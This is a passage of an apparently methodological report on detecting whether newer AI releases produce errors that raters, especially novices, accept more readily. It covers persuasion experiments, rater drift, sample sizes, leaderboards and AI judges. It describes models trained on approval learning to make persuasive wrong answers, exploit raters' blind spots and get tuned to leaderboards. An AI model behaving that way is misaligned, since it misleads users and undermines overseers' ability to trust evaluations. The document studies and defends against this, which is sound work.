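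A better test would present the same correct and incorrect answers in a plain and an assertive version, with different people judging each version. If assertive wording raises approval of both kinds of answer without reducing d′, it makes people more lenient. If it mainly raises approval of incorrect answers, it makes errors harder to notice. Running the test on answers from two releases would show how much of a rise in false approval remains when the answers are written in the same style.

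Even if the writing improved for harmless reasons, novices would still be accepting more mistakes, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the training never favoured approval, changing the reward would do little, and the developer might do better to add sources or show uncertainty more clearly.

### Testing the explanation and the training

Much of an answer's persuasiveness comes from its explanation. Researchers can measure this effect by showing some raters only the final answer and others the answer with its explanation. Suppose that novices approve 40% of an old release's wrong answers without explanations and 50% with them, and that the new release's figures are 42% and 64%. The effect of explanations has grown from 10 points to 22, which accounts for 12 points of the 14-point rise in false approval of explained answers.

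Raters also need to see correct answers under both conditions, because a good explanation should help raters recognise them. If the new explanations raise approval of correct and incorrect answers alike, they may only have made raters more lenient. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in sensitivity or criterion when AI advisers explained their decisions, but those explanations were mostly highlighted words, examples and short justifications.

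None of these tests shows what caused the explanations to change. To find out, researchers need to train copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for raters' approval and another for verified correctness. Wen and colleagues' control was rewarded for correctness, but their reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well. A third copy, rewarded for correct answers with clear explanations, would address this. If novices accepted its wrong answers as often as the approval-trained copy's, the likely cause would be better explanation in general. If more people accepted the approval-trained copy's wrong answers, even after matching for difficulty, the reward for approval would be the more likely cause.

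### When persuasion and accuracy separate

The largest relevant experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with AI models about political issues. They measured how far participants' views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

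In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

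Two versions of GPT-4o differed more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The March version is probably the one that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic April update. OpenAI hadn't published enough about the training for outsiders to say what caused either change.

The models may have been persuasive because they made many claims, not because some of those claims were false. A model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose mainly with the number of checkable claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. A model rewarded for persuasion could therefore become less accurate by making more claims, even if false claims were no more persuasive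 than true ones. To test this, a comparison of releases would need to match answers on the number of claims as well as the type of error.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Assertive wording didn't explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer words such as "definitely" than the humans did.

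People in these conversations could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. However, the participants were forming a view on a policy, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. Someone can also reach a reasonable view on immigration from a mixture of true and false claims, so a change of opinion can't be counted as a wrong answer.

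### Whether novices must come first

The 2026 experiments offer some support for the prediction that the least knowledgeable people are affected first. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference was statistically significant but small, so knowledge gave limited protection. These figures also don't show how many false claims each group accepted.

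In those experiments, the researchers aimed the persuasion at the public, but RLHF optimizes for the approval of whoever supplies the reward. If specialists rate the answers, training rewards errors that specialists miss, which may differ from those that novices miss.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, some with technical mistakes and others with invented references. Novices approve 80% of the technical mistakes but only 30% of the invented references, because they click on the links. Specialists approve 10% of the technical mistakes but 60% of the invented references, because they recognise the subject and don't look up the sources. Training on the specialists' approval then shifts the errors towards invented references:

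| | Technical mistakes | Invented references | Novices' false approval rate | Specialists' false approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 70% | 20% |
| After training | 40 | 60 | 50% | 40% |

The specialists' false approval rate doubles while the novices' rate falls, the opposite of what the early-warning hypothesis predicts. The specialists' habit of not checking citations in this example is realistic, since most of the experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study didn't set out to check them either.

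The result depends on novices catching some errors that specialists miss. If every error that fools a specialist also fools a novice, training on specialists' approval can't make the specialists' approval rate overtake the novices'. The novices' rate might still rise less, because it starts closer to 100%. The overlap between the errors each group misses probably varies by subject, with more overlap in a mathematical proof than in a report full of links.

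Automatic tests also miss errors. A program can pass every test its developer wrote and then crash on the first file a customer opens. Even a customer who knows nothing about programming can see at once that it doesn't work. If the judge is an AI, a model may even learn tricks that wouldn't fool any human rater, as probably happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

Current models learn from a mixture of professional raters, ordinary users and automatic checks. Outsiders usually don't know how much weight each source has, so they can't easily predict which group's false approval will rise first. One prediction is that it rises first among novices, and another is that it rises first among whoever supplies the reward. The GPT-4o episode fits both predictions, because the ordinary users who preferred the update belonged to the same population that had supplied the additional reward. A model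 trained mainly on specialists' ratings would provide a better test, because the two predictions would then differ.

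## Running the comparison from one model release to the next

To find out which group's false approval rises first, a team has to have the same groups of raters judge successive releases of a model. Collecting the ratings is fairly easy, but keeping everything except the model constant is harder because raters tend to become stricter over time.

### A design that two teams could share

Suppose a developer replaces one release with another, and two teams want to know whether the new release's mistakes are more convincing. One team works for the developer and the other for an outside institute. They should get similar results if both follow these steps:

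1. Collect new questions in one subject, with answers that the team can verify without the raters, for example by running tests. Keep the questions unpublished so that neither release could have trained on them.
2. Put every question to both releases once, with the same instructions and settings. Store the answers and mark them against the key.
3. Sort raters into novices, intermediates and experts by their measured checking ability in that subject, and keep the same panel for later releases.
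4. Choose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each release at random.
5. Show all three levels the same answers in random order, without saying which release wrote them. For each question, give half of each level the earlier release's answer and the other half the later release's, so that nobody sees a question twice.
6. Give everyone the same time, tools and instructions. Ask whether the answer is correct and how sure the rater is. Pay more for accurate verdicts, but don't tell raters which verdicts were right.
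7. Mix in *reference answers*, some sound and some with seeded errors, and use the same ones at every release.
8. Publish the planned analysis before the rating begins.

Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers keeps the raters' work manageable, since they would otherwise have to read hundreds of correct answers from a very accurate model to find a few mistakes. It also stops raters from becoming more suspicious of one release because it makes more errors. But when half the answers are wrong, raters will probably look harder for mistakes than ordinary users do, so the false approval rates may be lower than in everyday use. The team can still estimate total approval by putting the approval rates for correct and incorrect answers and the model's real accuracy into the approval identity.

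Raters who see the same seeded errors twice may remember them. One solution is to split the reference answers into four sets and each rater level into four groups. Each group judges one set and moves on to another at the next release. Every level then judges all four sets at each release, but nobody sees the same set again until the fifth release.

### Raters who become stricter

Keeping the same panel isn't enough, because raters can become harsher over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only votes between models whose versions hadn't changed. The share of votes that rated both answers as bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters active for at least a month, the monthly rise was 1.90 points. People who joined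 later were also harsher from their first vote, so replacing raters who leave would change a panel too.

At 1.90 points a month, the drift would reach about 11 points in the six months between two releases. If novices' approval of wrong answers fell by that much, it would hide most of a 15-point rise caused by the model. A panel might drift faster or more slowly, since Arena's voters judged two answers at once and wrote their own questions. Chen and colleagues also identified voters by their network addresses, so some apparent repeat voters may have been different people.

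To correct for the drift, they measured it on other models' votes and subtracted it from each model's own, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Reference answers allow the same correction. For example, if novices approve 50% of the earlier release's wrong answers in March and 58% of the later release's in September, the rise is 8 points. If their approval of seeded errors falls from 45% to 38% over the same period, correcting for that 7-point drop makes the rise 15 points.

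The design avoids most of this problem by showing both releases in the same sessions, so any drift affects both. The reference answers are then mainly useful for comparing rounds held months apart, but they can also help explain the drift. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether voters had raised their standards or had started reading more closely and noticing more flaws. Higher standards should lower approval of both sound and faulty reference answers, while closer reading should mainly lower approval of the faulty ones.

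### An example with two releases

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% between two releases, and every level approves 90% of the correct answers from both.

| Rater level | False approval rate | Total approval | Approval–correctness gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.09 |
| Intermediate | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.70 | −0.02 → −0.05 |

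The gap shrinks by 5.25 points for both novices and intermediates, even though novices are now much more likely to approve a wrong answer and the intermediates' false approval rate has hardly risen. The gain in accuracy hides this difference, so a team should track the false approval rate rather than the gap.

Novices accept fewer wrong answers in total from the later release, even though their false approval rate is higher, because the later release makes fewer mistakes. In every 100 answers, they accept 20 wrong ones from the earlier release and about 16 from the later one. Because the later release is 75% accurate, their false approval rate would have to pass 80% before they accepted more wrong answers than before. The later release is still safer for them to use, but its remaining mistakes are harder for them to catch.

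The novices' rate rises by 15 points and the experts' doesn't change, so the *difference in differences* (the change in one group minus the change in the other) is 15 points. For intermediates and experts it is 3 points. This calculation removes any influence that raises both groups' rates by the same number of points.

But the same change in the answers can move two groups' approval rates by different amounts. In the signal detection model, a shift that raises novices' approval of wrong answers from 50% to 65% would raise experts' approval from 10% to only 18.5%, because most wrong answers fall well short of the experts' threshold. The difference in differences would be 6.5 points, even though the answers had become more convincing to both groups by the same amount. A small positive difference is therefore weak evidence that novices were affected more.

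### How many wrong answers a study needs

To compare a false approval rate of f₁ for one release with f₂ for the next, the approximate number of judgements of wrong answers needed for each release is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂) ] / (f₂ − f₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting both rises and falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For 0.50 and 0.65, n is about 167. A release that is 75% accurate must answer about 670 questions to produce that many mistakes, and one that is 95% accurate must answer about 3,300. Using harder questions reduces the number needed, but the results then apply only to hard questions.

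Smaller effects require far more data. Detecting the intermediates' rise from 0.30 to 0.33 would take about 3,760 judgements per release, so most studies would wrongly report that rate as flat. Comparing novices with experts takes about 230 judgements from each level per release, because the experts' rate is uncertain too.

When a model is highly accurate, errors in the answer key also become a serious problem. Suppose the key marks 5 of every 100 answers wrong, but 2 of those 5 are actually correct. Experts who approve 10% of real mistakes and 90% of correct answers would then appear to approve 42% of the mistakes. The team should recheck every answer that the key marks wrong before showing any to raters.

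The figure of 167 assumes that the judgements are independent, but judgements from the same rater are correlated. A trusting novice tends to approve many wrong answers, so 20 judgements from one person provide less information than one each from 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers each rater judges and ρ is the correlation between one rater's judgements. If each novice judges 21 wrong answers from a release and ρ is 0.05, the requirement doubles to 334 judgements, from about 16 novices.

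Verdicts on the same answer are also correlated, because nearly everyone misses some mistakes. If five novices judge each wrong answer and the correlation is 0.3, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 2.2, to about 367. Those judgements require only about 73 different mistakes, so asking several people to judge each answer helps when mistakes are scarce.

A real study has both kinds of correlation, and its analysis should allow for both. Using the same raters for both releases recovers some of the lost precision, because a trusting novice is likely to trust both releases. Ignoring a correlation can make results look much too certain. Chen and colleagues' standard error was 0.07 when they allowed only for correlation among votes on the same pair of models, and 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation among votes cast in the same week.

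A team mainly worried about drifting standards could show raters a correct and an incorrect answer side by side and ask which is correct. Among the Arena votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, which suggests such choices are steadier than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Under the signal detection model, the novices in the example would choose correctly 82% of the time for the earlier release and 74% for the later one. Detecting that smaller change would take about 415 pairs per release, and users normally see only one answer.

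### Which wrong answers to compare

A changed mix of mistakes could explain the example's entire rise in novices' false approval rate, as with the translation system that lost its obvious errors. Suppose the earlier release makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. Novices approve 30% of the obvious mistakes and 70% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. The later release corrects all the obvious mistakes, keeps the subtle ones and makes 5 new ones. Novices still approve 70% of the subtle mistakes and approve 45% of the new ones, so their false approval rate rises to 65%.

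Wen and colleagues dealt with this by using only questions that both models got wrong. Here, that would correctly show no change, with a rate of 70% for both releases. But it would leave out the 5 new mistakes, and in another study the new mistakes might be the most important ones, because training might have replaced correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. Shared mistakes also tend to come from difficult questions, where novices may already approve so many wrong answers that their rate has little room to rise. And because only 20 of the 100 questions produce shared mistakes, finding 167 of them would take about 835 questions.

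The team should report the false approval rate for all mistakes and, separately, for mistakes that both releases make. If only the rate for all mistakes rises, the later release is probably making a different mix of errors. If both rates rise, its answers have probably become more convincing.

### Votes from public leaderboards

Public leaderboards already collect many votes on new releases, and some have compared groups of raters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test in which Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged a sample of the site's comparisons. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per pair. The table shows how often raters chose the same answer.

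| Models compared | Voters and each expert | The two experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper attributes most of the difference between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible for the comparison with Llama, but in the comparison with GPT-3.5, the voters agreed with one expert more often than the other expert did. *VisionArena* (2024) did a similar test with questions about images and found 72% agreement between users and experts and 77% among experts, excluding ties.

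Neither test gives a false approval rate, because people chose the answer they preferred and there was no answer key. In the Berkeley test, the experts were also told to check facts, so some of the difference could come from effort. Graduate students would also count as intermediates in many subjects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) similarly treats 58 people, most of them graduate students, as expert-level raters.

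In November 2025 the company that runs the site, then called LMArena, introduced a ranking called Arena Expert. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, it includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost the same general score (1460 and 1465), but on expert prompts Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. LMArena interprets such differences as showing what experts prefer.

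Arena Expert, however, sorts prompts rather than raters. Arena's help page lists it as a prompt filter, alongside filters for occupations, and mentions no test of voters' knowledge. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* indicates that in the text rankings only the person who wrote a prompt votes on the answers, so the voters behind the two scores probably do differ. But their questions differ too. Opus could lead on expert prompts because it is better at difficult questions, even if all the voters check answers equally well. Two people also rarely vote on answers to the same question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes one set of these votes, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models.

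These scores could still help a team decide when to run a full comparison. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards by category and date, so anyone can compare a developer's successive models. Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while one version of Grok 4.1 scored 25 points lower on them. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly improved on expert prompts relative to general ones. Grok 4.1 might have become more appealing to people who can't check its answers, or it might have improved more at everyday conversation.

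A change in how Arena labels prompts could also produce a false trend. The share of prompts labelled as tests of following instructions dropped largely because Arena switched in 2025 to a different AI model for assigning prompts to categories.

SEAL Showdown, run by the data company Scale AI, groups its raters. Scale AI can verify its users' country, education, profession, language and age, but none of these shows how well they can check an answer. The panel also isn't representative of the public, since 88.6% of users have a degree, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users vote on replies in their own conversations, and they strongly prefer long ones. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, but this can't show whether the longer answers were correct.

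Of these groupings, profession is the closest proxy for a rater's ability to check answers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took job titles from users' résumés and used a language model to sort them into 12 professions. Profession affected which models people preferred even after the researchers controlled for topic. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other users did.

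Here too, people judged answers to their own questions. Gu and colleagues found that professionals ask harder questions in their own fields, especially in medicine and law. The difference in difficulty was smaller in software, but the engineers may still have preferred Claude because it was better at the problems they set.

Arena or Scale could get much closer to a proper comparison by occasionally showing users a question with a verified answer and one model's response. Thousands of people with different levels of knowledge would then judge the same outputs. A short test with planted errors would let the company sort these people by how well they catch mistakes instead of by job title.

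### AI judges in place of a rater level

AI judges are cheaper than any panel, but they may often disagree with experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 prompts in their field, the professionals chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and the psychologists' 64%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the more general questions in the *Chatbot Arena* test, GPT-4 had agreed with the graduate students 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the site's voters had.

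GPT-4 is an old model, and current AI judges have far more knowledge. Researchers have also found ways to guide them. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's set of 1,346 professional tasks, gives its AI judges examples scored by experts, which is meant to make them less likely to favour their own outputs.

High agreement with experts isn't enough to make an AI judge a good substitute for them. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time. A team should use verified answers to measure how often the judge approves correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones. It should repeat the measurement for each release, because a new release may make kinds of mistakes that the judge misses.

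Replacing the novices is no easier. A capable model that plays a novice still has knowledge a novice lacks, and a weaker model makes different mistakes than a person does. A judge that approves 50% of wrong answers might seem to match the novices in the example but approve the half they reject. The team could only find out by comparing verdicts answer by answer, which requires real novices. AI judges are more useful for supporting the panel. They can look for errors in the answer key, sort mistakes by type so the team can match them across releases, and screen versions of the model that never reach the panel.

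### Responding to a warning and protecting the panel

A developer should decide before seeing the ratings what result would delay a release. With 230 independent judgements from each level for each release, a difference in differences of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. One reasonable rule is to delay the release if the whole interval is above zero and a repeat with new questions gives a similar result. The team would then check the rival explanations, especially whether the remaining errors are subtler.

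If those explanations fail, the developer can study the wrong answers that novices approve and experts reject. If many of them contain invented statistics, the developer could check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with statistics, and retrain it on ratings from people who have the sources and time to check the figures. It could also give less weight to ordinary users' ratings, or use automatic checks where the subject allows them.

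Training directly on the panel's ratings would ruin the measurement. The model would learn to produce answers that these raters approve, including wrong answers whose errors they tend to miss. The experts' false approval rate could then rise too, and their verdicts would no longer show what the novices were missing. Public leaderboards already face this problem. Willison's weblog quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top of Arena. The version that Meta released was not tuned this way and ranked lower.

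Using the panel to choose between versions causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 167 wrong answers each, and the novices' underlying false approval rate is 50% for all of them. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 44% on average, by chance. The developer would choose that version and underestimate its false approval rate by about 6 points. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would correct the estimate.

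The people who train the model should therefore not see the panel's individual ratings while the questions are still in use. Under a similar rule, Scale AI doesn't give outside parties the preference data behind its leaderboard rankings, or closely similar data from the previous 60 days. A developer that runs its own panel would need to withhold the ratings from its training staff, which is easier if an outside institute holds them.

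The training staff still need examples to work from, so the institute can give them a batch of questions and verdicts that it won't use again, then test the retrained model with new questions. It should also recruit new raters at each level and sort them with the same seeded items. If the new raters reject wrong answers that the regular panel approves, the model may have learned to exploit the panel's particular weaknesses.
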